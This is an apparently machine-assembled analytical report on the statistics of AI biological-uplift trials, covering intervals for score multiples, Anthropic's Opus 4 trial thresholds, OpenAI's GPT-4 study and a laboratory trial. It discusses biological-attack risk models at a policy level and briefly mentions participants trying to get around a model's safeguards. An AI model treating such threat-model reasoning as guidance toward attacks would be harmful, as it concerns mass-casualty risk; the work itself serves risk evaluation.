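Organisers can reduce the noise by assigning more of the participants to the control group. With 18 participants, 13 in the control group and five with the model would be close to the best split for the Opus 4 scores, but it would narrow the interval by only about 8% on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic), much less than recruiting more people would.

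### Three ways to calculate an interval

**The log-ratio interval**, also called a delta-method interval, treats errors in the multiple as proportional. For Opus 4, with the ± as a standard deviation and nine people per group, the steps are (own arithmetic):

1. Divide each standard error by its mean: 4.33 ÷ 25 = 0.173 and 4.33 ÷ 63 = 0.069.
2. Square both results, add them and take the square root: 0.186.
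3. Take the natural logarithm of the multiple: ln 2.52 = 0.924.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 × 0.186 = 0.366, which gives 0.559 and 1.290.
5. Convert back from logarithms: the 95% interval is 1.75 to 3.63.

A simpler version skips the logarithm and gives 2.52 ± 0.92, or 1.60 to 3.44. This interval is symmetric, but intervals for ratios are generally skewed, as *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* points out. Using the logarithm corrects for this by making the upper side longer.

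With nine people per group, the main weakness is the 1.96 multiplier, which is appropriate only when the true spread of scores is known. Nine people give only a rough estimate of that spread. A multiplier of about 2.2 is more appropriate and widens the interval to roughly 1.67–3.81 (own arithmetic). Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, also warn that delta-method intervals can mislead when samples are small or the denominator is close to zero.

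**Fieller's interval** avoids dividing by the noisy control mean. The analyst multiplies the control mean by a candidate multiple and checks whether the result differs from the assisted mean by more than chance would explain. For a candidate of 4, the gap is 63 − 4 × 25 = −37 points, with a standard error of √(4.33² + 4² × 4.33²) = 17.9. That gap is 2.07 standard errors from zero, above the cutoff of 1.96, so the analyst rejects 4. For a candidate of 3.5, the gap is only 1.55 standard errors, so the analyst keeps 3.5. The interval consists of all the candidates that aren't rejected, and runs from 1.82 to 3.88 (own arithmetic).

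Fieller's method can give an interval with no upper limit. If the observed control mean is less than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the true control mean could be close to zero, so the analyst can't reject even an enormous multiple. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* describes three possible results: a finite interval, two separate unbounded ranges, or all real numbers. The unbounded results correctly reflect how little the data limit the ratio. Franz cites a proof that the coverage of any method that always gives a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far below the stated 95%. In one published data set he reanalysed, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while the other methods gave upper limits below 10.

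Fieller's method still assumes that the group means follow a bell curve. That is doubtful for a mean of nine plan scores if one or two participants scored far higher than the rest.

**The bootstrap** uses the participants' own scores instead of assuming a bell curve. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) describes it for comparing the speed of computer systems. Applied to plan scores, it works like this:

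1. Draw a new control group of the same size at random from the control scores, putting each score back after drawing it, so some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the assisted group.
3. Divide the new assisted mean by the new control mean.
4. Repeat thousands of times and sort the ratios.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest form the 95% interval.

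The invented trial from the start of the report has four people in each group, few enough to work out every possible bootstrap draw. The bootstrap interval is 1.80 to 3.83, compared with 1.62 to 3.85 for the log-ratio method and 1.71 to 4.24 for Fieller's method (own arithmetic). The bootstrap interval is the narrowest because redrawing the same few scores understates how much new people's scores would vary. Franz found that bootstrap intervals cover the true value slightly less often than they should with fewer than 15 observations.

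The bootstrap also fails when most scores are zero. In Reflection AI's trial, only one of the ten Beam participants can have scored above zero, given the published totals. About 35% of redrawn Beam groups (0.9¹⁰, own arithmetic) would therefore contain only zeros, making the multiple undefined because its denominator would be zero.

Nobody outside Anthropic can run a bootstrap on the Opus 4 trial, because the company published group averages and not individual scores. That leaves Fieller's method and the delta method. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) found in simulations that Fieller's was more accurate for some kinds of data when samples were 50 or smaller, although the delta method did about as well after a correction for bias. The smallest sample in those simulations was 20, more than twice the size of Anthropic's groups. Franz recommends the delta method and the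 ordinary bootstrap only if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its mean. The control group in the Opus 4 trial meets that condition if the ± is a standard deviation (a ratio of 0.17), but not if it is a standard error (0.52).

### What the ± could mean in the Opus 4 trial

Anthropic did not explain what its ± means. It could be the standard deviation of individual plans, half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean, or the standard error of the mean. The table gives the 95% interval under each reading, using nine people per group and a multiplier of 1.96 (own arithmetic).

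| If ± is | Opus 4, log-ratio | Opus 4, Fieller | Sonnet 4, log-ratio | Sonnet 4, Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation | 1.75–3.63 | 1.82–3.88 | 1.15–2.46 | 1.19–2.61 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.44–4.41 | 1.56–5.35 | 0.94–3.01 | 1.00–3.61 |
| A standard error | 0.84–7.5 | No upper limit | 0.54–5.3 | No upper limit |

Group size affects the interval much less than the reading does. With eight people per group, the first interval would be 1.71–3.71, and with ten it would be 1.78–3.56.

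If the ± is a standard error, the control mean is 25 ÷ 13 = 1.92 standard errors above zero, just short of the 1.96 needed to rule out zero at 95% confidence. Fieller's method then rejects multiples from 0 to about 1.05 for Opus 4 but none higher. As noted earlier, a standard error that large would mean most control plans scored close to 0% or 100%, which is unlikely.

It's harder to choose between the other two. If the ± is half of a 95% interval, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is quite plausible. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic uses ± for the uncertainty of an average, reporting that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of clearly harmful requests. At that rate, individual responses, each counted as harmless or not, would have a standard deviation of about 12.4 points (√(98.43 × 1.57), own arithmetic), so the 0.30 can't be a standard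 deviation. Different teams may have written the two sections, so this isn't conclusive, but it makes the narrowest intervals in the table less safe to rely on.

On either reading, the data are good evidence that Opus 4 raised plan scores, but they don't show whether it doubled or tripled them. For Sonnet 4, the reading also affects whether the interval includes a multiple of 1, which means no uplift. Anthropic could clarify which reading is correct by adding a few words to a caption.

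### One control group for two models

Anthropic divided both models' scores by the same control mean, so the two multiples share its error. If the control group scored too low by chance, both multiples are too high. If the ± is a standard deviation, the errors of the two multiples have a correlation of about 0.83 (own calculation). Agreement between two results from the same trial is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate trials.

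Comparing the models with each other removes this problem, because the control mean cancels out. The ratio of 1.5 between the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups has a log-ratio interval of 1.21 to 1.87 (own arithmetic). The trial therefore measured the gap between the two models more precisely than either model's uplift. Sharing a control group also saves money, some of which could pay for more control participants.

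### Graders and repeated plans

The intervals include only some of the variation between graders. If several graders each mark a random selection of plans, their disagreements increase the spread of scores and so widen the interval. But if one strict grader marks every plan, the strictness doesn't change the spread and can't be detected from the scores. Taking five points off every plan in the Opus 4 trial would change the multiple from 2.52 to 58 ÷ 20 = 2.9, and adding five would change it to 68 ÷ 30 = 2.3 (own arithmetic). The worst arrangement is for one grader to mark the control plans and another the assisted plans, because nobody could then separate the model's effect from the difference between the graders.

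Having two people grade each plan reduces random grading error but not the differences between participants. Suppose the total standard deviation is 13 points and grading error alone has a standard deviation of 6. Differences between participants then have a standard deviation of √(13² − 6²) = 11.5 points, and averaging two graders lowers the total only from 13 to 12.3 (own arithmetic). Adding participants would usually be a better use of the money.

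Organisers can also ask each participant for several plans, but five plans from one person give less information than one plan each from five people, because someone who searches well will probably do so every time. The usual adjustment divides the number of plans by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of plans per person and r is the correlation between plans by the same person. If nine people write five plans each and r is 0.5, the 45 plans carry as much information as 45 ÷ 3 = 15 independent ones. With the Opus 4 scores, an analyst who treated all 45 plans as independent would report an interval of 2.14–2.97 instead of 1.90–3.34 (own arithmetic).

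Zhang criticised earlier uplift studies for having only 8–10 participants, but part of Zhang's own study has a similar limit. The planned allocation for its six sets of questions comes to 394 answers (own arithmetic), all from the same ten people. To compare the style of the answers, the researchers used mixed models, which account for differences between participants and so avoid treating each answer as if it came from a new person. An interval for uplift also needs to account for repeated answers from the same person.

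### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The first large trial of this kind had more participants, but still too few for conclusive results. OpenAI published it in January 2024. The participants were 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The study randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Each participant completed five tasks in random order within a five-hour session.

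Only the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Students used the standard model, and some spent time trying to get around its safeguards. A larger gain among experts could therefore come from their training or from their version of the model.

| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
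| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI also measured innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found each task, and saw no clear benefit on any of them. It ran a one-sided t-test, which can detect only an improvement, for each combination of measure, task and cohort. With five measures, five tasks and two cohorts, that made 50 tests.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, a problem called multiple comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, each test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. Fifty independent tests would produce 2.5 on average, with a 92% chance of at least one (own arithmetic). OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, each result needed a p-value below 0.1%. None met that threshold, and a second kind of test, which compares ranks instead of averages, gave the same outcome.

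OpenAI also counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without it, but none of the differences was statistically significant under Barnard's exact test, which is suited to small counts. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Thresholds of 9 and 10 were of little use because so few people reached them on most tasks.

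OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, but acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction for multiple comparisons. The footnote doesn't identify the cohort, but it probably refers to the experts. With 25 people per group, their gain of 0.88 would be significant if total accuracy had a standard deviation below about 1.9 points. The students' gain of 0.25 would need one below about 0.5 (own arithmetic), which is hard to believe on a 10-point scale.

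### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction. In his view, the correction guards against searching through many unrelated results without a hypothesis, while this study was testing one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably made the mistake by accident, but that it hid a result that should worry people.

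Marcus is right that a single question needs no correction, provided the researchers chose the test before they saw the data. OpenAI does not say that it named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance. If it did, the result in the footnote should have been the main finding. Otherwise, picking total accuracy afterwards because it gave a significant result is the kind of selection that the correction is meant to guard against. Marcus called for a larger follow-up with experts and one pre-registered test.

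Even the uncorrected result may be weaker evidence than it appears. When a result is in the expected direction, a one-sided test at 5% has the same threshold as a two-sided test at 10%, so the usual 95% interval for the experts' gain could still include zero.

Marcus also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison assumes the five results were independent, but the same people did all five tasks. If the experts assigned to GPT-4 happened to be more able, they would tend to do better on every task. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results on different tasks, the chance of all five favouring GPT-4 by luck would be 1 in 6 (own arithmetic).

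Marcus's most striking figure comes from a single task, on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the bar, compared with one of 25 without it. This is a fourfold increase, but its log-ratio interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. If the model made no difference, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time (own arithmetic). Marcus presented the result as a reason for a larger study, which is all the data support.

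OpenAI gave a different reason not to rely on significance. Standard statistical methods mainly prevent false positives, but when a developer tests a model for danger, a false negative may be far worse. The table applies this to a trial with 25 people per group and a dangerous model that raises scores by 0.7 standard deviations (own arithmetic).

| Level a result must reach | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Dangerous models missed |
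|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (5% divided by 50 tests) | 0.1% | 73% |
| 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% |

Suppose harmless and dangerous models are equally common and a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1, the total harm for 100 models of each kind is about 730 at the corrected level, 205 at 5% and 70 at 20%. OpenAI's argument therefore counts against its own correction. The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, but the corrected level would give the lowest total of the three only if false alarms were far worse than missed dangers.

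A looser significance level also has a drawback, because a significant result shows only that there is some uplift, which may be too small to matter. Zhang's comparison of answer styles used a less strict correction than Bonferroni, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the share of false alarms among significant results rather than the chance of any false alarm.

### How many people a trial needs

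**Statistical power** is the chance that a trial will find a significant effect if the effect is real. For a difference between two means, the usual formula for 80% power with a two-sided 5% test is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. If plan scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and the organisers want to detect a difference of 10 points, they need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (13 ÷ 10)² = 26.5, or 27 people per group. With nine per group, the smallest difference they could detect with 80% power is about 17 points, which is the difference Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4. If a model raised scores from 25% to 35%, a multiple of 1.4, a trial with nine per group would find a significant difference only about a third of the time (own arithmetic).

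Showing that a model helps takes far fewer people than measuring how much it helps. Nine people per group were plenty to detect a 38-point difference, but the multiple remained vague. If the means and standard deviations stayed the same, larger groups would narrow the log-ratio interval as follows (own arithmetic):

| People per group | 95% interval around 2.52× |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1.75–3.63 |
| 25 | 2.02–3.14 |
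| 50 | 2.16–2.94 |
| 100 | 2.26–2.81 |

Recruiting 100 people per group would be expensive and risky, because every participant learns something about biological threats. OpenAI limited its study to 100 people in total partly for that reason. Each repeat of the study would also teach a new set of people.

A power calculation also depends on guesses about the results. For the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people per group for 90% power, and they recruited 76 and 77. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed, which would have required roughly 115 people per group (own arithmetic). In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the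 model group completed the tasks.

With so few successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect one of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.4% (own arithmetic), so if the models had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would probably have missed it.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

A difference that is not statistically significant could be due to chance, but it could also be real. The laboratory trial's risk ratio of 0.79 has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about two and a half. After its trial with 15 teams, RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might overstate the results,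 since the study looked only at planning.

Whether a result is significant can also depend on small choices, such as which participants to include. In the laboratory trial's cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Only the second result is significant, but the risk ratios are almost the same, 1.25 and 1.28.

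The researchers did not treat their main result as proof of no uplift. They combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of effect. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. Participants with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps aren't independent, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones.

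Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that seeking statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies. They prefer detailed measurements at each stage and accounts of how people used the model, which developers could use to decide what kind of help to block. With five people per group, these are probably the most useful results a study can produce. But nobody can tell from a description of ten people whether the difference between groups came from the model or from luck, so a developer who wants to publish a multiple still needs a larger trial and an uncertainty interval.

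## Deriving a threshold from a model of the risk

Even a precise multiple doesn't show whether a model needs stricter safeguards. For that, a developer needs a limit, and Anthropic says its limits of 2.8× and 5× come from an analysis of real-world threats. The standard way to analyse such a threat is to multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

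Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success kills a million people. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. This is a long-run average. At these rates, an attack succeeds about once in a thousand years, and nobody dies in the other years.

A limit on uplift then follows from how much extra harm the developer will accept. If the baseline is 1,000 expected deaths a year and the developer will accept 1,800 more, the total may rise to 2,800, and the limit is 2.8×. With a baseline of 100, accepting the same increase would give a limit of 19× (1,900 ÷ 100), so a limit stated as a multiple means little unless the baseline is also given.

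### When a score ratio equals a risk ratio

A plan-scoring trial measures rubric points, not expected harm. The ratio of scores equals the ratio of expected harm only if the chance of success is proportional to the plan score, the AI model changes nothing else about an attempt, and the number of attempts stays the same.

If the chance of success is proportional to the score, doubling the score doubles the chance, and a plan with no points has no chance. A chance that rises steadily with the score isn't necessarily proportional to it. Suppose the first 20 points in the Opus 4 trial rewarded facts that anyone can look up and that don't help an attacker. The chance of success would then be proportional to the points above 20, and the ratio would be (63 − 20) ÷ (25 − 20) = 8.6 instead of 2.5 (own arithmetic).

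An attacker also has to get materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police. If people with and without the model are equally likely to manage all this, the ratio stays at 2.52. It would be higher if the model also helped with these steps, and lower if people who had copied a plan from a model understood it less well and got stuck more often.

The assumption that the number of attempts stays constant may be the least safe, because more people might try an attack if a model makes it look feasible. If Opus 4 multiplied the chance of success by 2.52 and also doubled the number of attempts, expected harm would rise by a factor of 5.04, just over Anthropic's upper limit (own arithmetic). A plan-scoring trial can't detect an increase in attempts, since the organisers recruit everyone who takes part. Better planning could also increase the harm from each successful attack.

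### Three ways to turn 25% and 63% into a chance of success

The table applies three assumptions to the Opus 4 scores, and the calculations are this report's own. The first row treats the score as the chance of success, but any proportional relationship would give the same ratio.

| Assumption | Chance without the model | Chance with Opus 4 | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
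| Success is proportional to the score | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 380 |
| An attack has five independent steps, each with a chance equal to the score | 0.25⁵ = 0.1% | 0.63⁵ = 9.9% | About 100 | 98 |
| Any critical failure is fatal | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 0 |

The same plans can give a multiple of 2.5, a multiple of 100 or no multiple, depending on the assumption. The five-step assumption gives the largest multiple because its baseline is much lower, but it adds only about a quarter as many successes as the first assumption.

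The figure of 100 is also calculated as if everyone in a group had scored the average. Under the five-step assumption, someone who scores 50% is 32 times as likely to succeed as someone who scores 25%, so a few strong participants raise the control group's chance a lot. If the ± 13% in Anthropic's results is a standard deviation and scores follow a bell curve, averaging over individuals gives a chance of about 0.5% for the control group and 14% for the AI-assisted group. The ratio is then about 30 (own arithmetic), which is still far above any limit Anthropic has published.

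The zeros in the last row do not show that the risk is zero. If nine people used Opus 4 and all made critical failures, the true share of such users who would write a sound plan could still be as high as 28%. At that share, a group of nine would have about a 5% chance of producing no sound plans (0.72⁹, own arithmetic). Real attackers could also find and fix their mistakes.

A mapping between the extremes assumes that attackers can fix some failures. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. If an attacker has a 50% chance of fixing each failure, the chance of fixing all of them is 0.5^4.3 = 5.1% with Mythos Preview and 0.5^6.6 = 1.0% with Opus 4.6, a ratio of 4.9. If the chance of fixing each failure is 90%, the ratio is only 1.3 (own arithmetic). So a developer that counts critical failures still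 has to estimate how easily people recover from them, which a two-day writing task can't measure.

### What Anthropic has published about 5× and 2.8×

Both limits already appear in the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic says there that it had pre-registered a different criterion, under which an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate that a model needed the stricter safeguards, and a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. It then derived the two multiples from "further threat analysis" and describes them as limits for a "real-world" uplift trial. It adopted similar limits for written plans.

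In the later card, for Opus 4, Anthropic repeats the 5× and 2.8× figures but no longer describes the trial they were meant for as "real-world". A reader who sees only that card could easily think Anthropic derived the figures for plan scores, when it derived them for something closer to an actual attempt and then reused them for plan scores.

Neither card contains the calculation. Both say that Anthropic's best estimates of how uplift in a trial translates into the real world "rely on a probabilistic model", but Anthropic has not published the model with either card. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that explains the stricter safeguards for Opus 4, doesn't derive the limits either.

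| What a reader would need to check the limits | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | No figure; the number of potential attackers is one of its stated uncertainties |
| Chance of success without AI | No figure; the process is "prone to failure" and often has bottleneck steps |
| Harm per success | No figure; the main concern is the largest consequences, such as pandemics |
| Extra harm it would accept | No figure; 2.8× keeps risk "at acceptable levels" |
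| Link between plan scores and success | None; it uses similar limits "to be conservative" |

Anthropic says it withholds the details of its threat models to avoid making attempted misuse more likely. That is a good reason not to name a pathogen or the step at which a model would help most, but a much weaker reason to withhold how much expected harm the company considers acceptable, which would be of little use to an attacker. The company may also not have settled on an amount. In its September 2025 post on biological risk, Anthropic says its staff debate the size of the risk and even whether they can meaningfully estimate it. A figure as specific as 2.8 looks like the output of a calculation, but without the inputs, outsiders can't tell whether a reasonable change to one of them would have produced 2 or 4.

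### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg (2025) made the lack of a derivation one of their main complaints in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. They examined what eight AI developers had published about their biological tests and used the Opus 4 trial as an example of a result that outsiders can't interpret. They couldn't tell where the limits came from, and Anthropic had not published the rubric behind the 25% baseline. They also pointed out that five times 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%.

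Ho and Berg were also unsure what Anthropic meant by "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", which it gives in brackets as an alternative to 5×. They suggested that raw uplift might be the score difference divided by the assisted score, although they found this less natural than a plain difference. For Opus 4 it would be (63 − 25) ÷ 63 = 0.60. With a multiple of exactly 5, it would be 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 (own arithmetic). On this reading, the words in brackets restate the 5× limit, which would explain the brackets.

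The pre-registered 80% in the Sonnet 3.7 card instead suggests an absolute score for the assisted group. Both readings explain 0.8 exactly, so the published documents don't settle which is correct.

Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary but doubt that it explains everything, since the range of possible scores is hardly dangerous information. They add that a developer may prefer not to find a danger that would delay its release, so readers might reasonably trust outside organisations' tests more. Anthropic had still disclosed more than its rivals. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had set no clear risk thresholds for their individual tests.

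Despite all this, they concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stricter safeguards to Opus 4. They reasoned that low test scores are good evidence of low risk, while high scores are ambiguous, and that ambiguity is enough to justify a precaution. This defence covers Opus 4, where the limits mattered only because the model came close to one of them. But Anthropic also counted Sonnet 4's 1.70× as evidence that it did not need the stricter safeguards, and the defence doesn't cover that conclusion, which depends much more on 2.8× being the right number.

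Anthropic's September 2025 post discusses some of the same issues but doesn't mention Epoch AI. Ho and Berg had reported sceptics' common objection that written tests ignore tacit knowledge. Anthropic answered such sceptics by citing its small 2024 laboratory pilot, in which even participants who had only the internet did well. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts think, and said it was co-sponsoring a larger study. The post doesn't explain where the 5× and 2.8× figures came from.

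Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. From a single case we can learn that a determined person can acquire such skills, but not how often people who try will fail. Ho and Berg think that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, but that only physical trials can answer them.

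### Whether the same limits are conservative for written plans

Anthropic argues that similar limits can be used on written plans because a real attack involves obstacles that writing a plan doesn't, such as materials, tacit knowledge and persistence. If a model helps less in reality than on paper, one that stays under 2.8× on paper will also stay under 2.8× in reality, so applying the limit to written plans is conservative.

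The obstacles reduce everyone's chance of success, but the ratio stays the same if they reduce it by the same factor for people with and without the model. Written trials overstate the ratio only if something narrows the relative gap between the groups. This could happen if unassisted people learn from their mistakes over several months and catch up, or if the model mostly helps with writing things down.

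If an attack is a chain of steps and the model helps with each one, written trials understate the ratio instead. The table shows my own calculation of the score multiples that would correspond to Anthropic's limits for different numbers of steps. It assumes that the steps are independent and that each has a chance of success equal to the plan score.

| Steps | Score multiple equal to 2.8× in reality | Score multiple equal to 5× in reality | Opus 4 in reality | Sonnet 4 in reality |
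|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 5.00 | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 6.4× | 2.8× |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 16× | 4.7× |
| 5 | 1.23 | 1.38 | 102× | 13× |

With two steps, Opus 4 is over the upper limit. With five, a developer would have to worry about any score multiple above 1.23, and even Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared, would be far over 5×. So whether the limits are conservative depends on which mapping is more accurate. Anthropic describes a process with many steps that are prone to failure, which resembles the chain more than a single step. But like the seven-step example earlier, this chain underestimates the control group's chance of success, because it allows no retries and treats the steps as independent.

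### The laboratory trial

The most direct evidence comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, February 2026). Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. The assisted group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Opus 4 was available from the first day. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were switched off for this group.

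The five tasks together imitated the work of producing a virus, without using a dangerous one. Participants received goals but no instructions and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers pre-registered completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. They counted people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures.

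| | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 (own arithmetic) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 (own arithmetic) |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pooled estimate, core tasks | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
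| Pooled estimate, a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and the subject experts expected a ratio close to the multiples in Anthropic's written trials, and they overestimated how well both groups would do. The two pooled estimates come from the Bayesian model described earlier and have credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

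Opus 4's multiple of 2.53 in written trials lies inside the laboratory trial's intervals for completion and for a typical task, though close to the top of both. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that uplift was 2.5 in written trials and absent in a real laboratory.

The two kinds of trial also cover different parts of an attack. Anthropic's participants planned how to acquire a weapon. In the laboratory trial, the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, so the models could not help obtain them. Participants also did each task separately instead of combining them into one project. A model could be very useful for planning and of little use in laboratory work, so the two trials could give different results and both be correct.

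The novices may not have got the best out of the models either. Forty per cent of the assisted group never uploaded an image to a model, despite four hours of training beforehand. But people who used the models more did no better on the cell culture task, the only one with enough successes for such an analysis, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that hands-on skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the assisted group came to think the models had helped them less, while the unassisted group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

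The models seemed to help people make progress even when they did not complete the full task. The assisted group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the control group. In a step-by-step analysis, the estimated probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. In the hardest planning task, however, the assisted group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong details. A written plan might earn points for the same confident but faulty answers if the graders missed the errors.

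The trial is evidence against the five-step mapping. If models multiplied the chance of completing a chain of laboratory tasks by 100, or even by 10, a trial of this size would very probably have shown it. The pooled estimates also suggest that uplift doesn't simply multiply across tasks. Three independent tasks with an uplift of 1.42 each would give 1.42³ = 2.9 for the sequence (own arithmetic), but the estimate for the core tasks is only 1.32. This gives some support to Anthropic's assumption that written trials overstate real uplift, at least for novices doing laboratory work in mid-2025.

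One could treat this as the "real-world" trial for which Anthropic devised its limits. The upper end of every interval in the table is below 2.8, which would place the mid-2025 models in the acceptable range. The researchers caution that their results may not suit a worst-case estimate, because biology-specific models have since improved and people's ability to get help from models will probably change. Ho and Berg had anticipated that such trials could make uplift look too large, because a supplied laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, or too small, because the studies are short and use paid volunteers.

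### Published methods of converting results into risk

Developers can publish this kind of calculation. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the research group GovAI, sets out every input for one scenario in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Luca Righetti, also a senior author of the laboratory trial, drew on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

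His model extends the three-part formula to six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He compares today's risk with a scenario in which AI coaches people through both laboratory work and attack planning, with no further safeguards. Two of the parameters account for most of the change, and the last row of the table multiplies them (own arithmetic).

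| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Increase in attempts by capable people | 2× | 22× | 20× |

The annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, roughly sevenfold. This is much less than the increase for graduates, partly because PhDs initially account for about half of the capable attempts (0.009 of 0.017 a year, own arithmetic), and their capable attempts only double. A multiple measured among novices can therefore be very different from the multiple for the risk as a whole. The model also doesn't meet the condition that the number of attempts stays the same, because Righetti assumes that graduates become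 twice as likely to try.

Righetti ties his scenario to two results that a trial could produce. A randomised trial would have to show that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus, and a panel like RAND's would have to rate AI-assisted attack plans as "satisfactory". The first criterion is a difference in success rates and the second is an absolute standard, so neither is a multiple. None of RAND's 15 plans met the second criterion.

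When few people succeed, the difference in completion rates is easier to apply than a multiple. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points (own calculation), which is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 were below a 10-point criterion. The ratio from the same data could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The comparison with the criterion is only approximate, because most participants had not yet graduated and the tasks were simpler than real work.

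Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

| | Today | With the AI coach | Ratio (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 7 |
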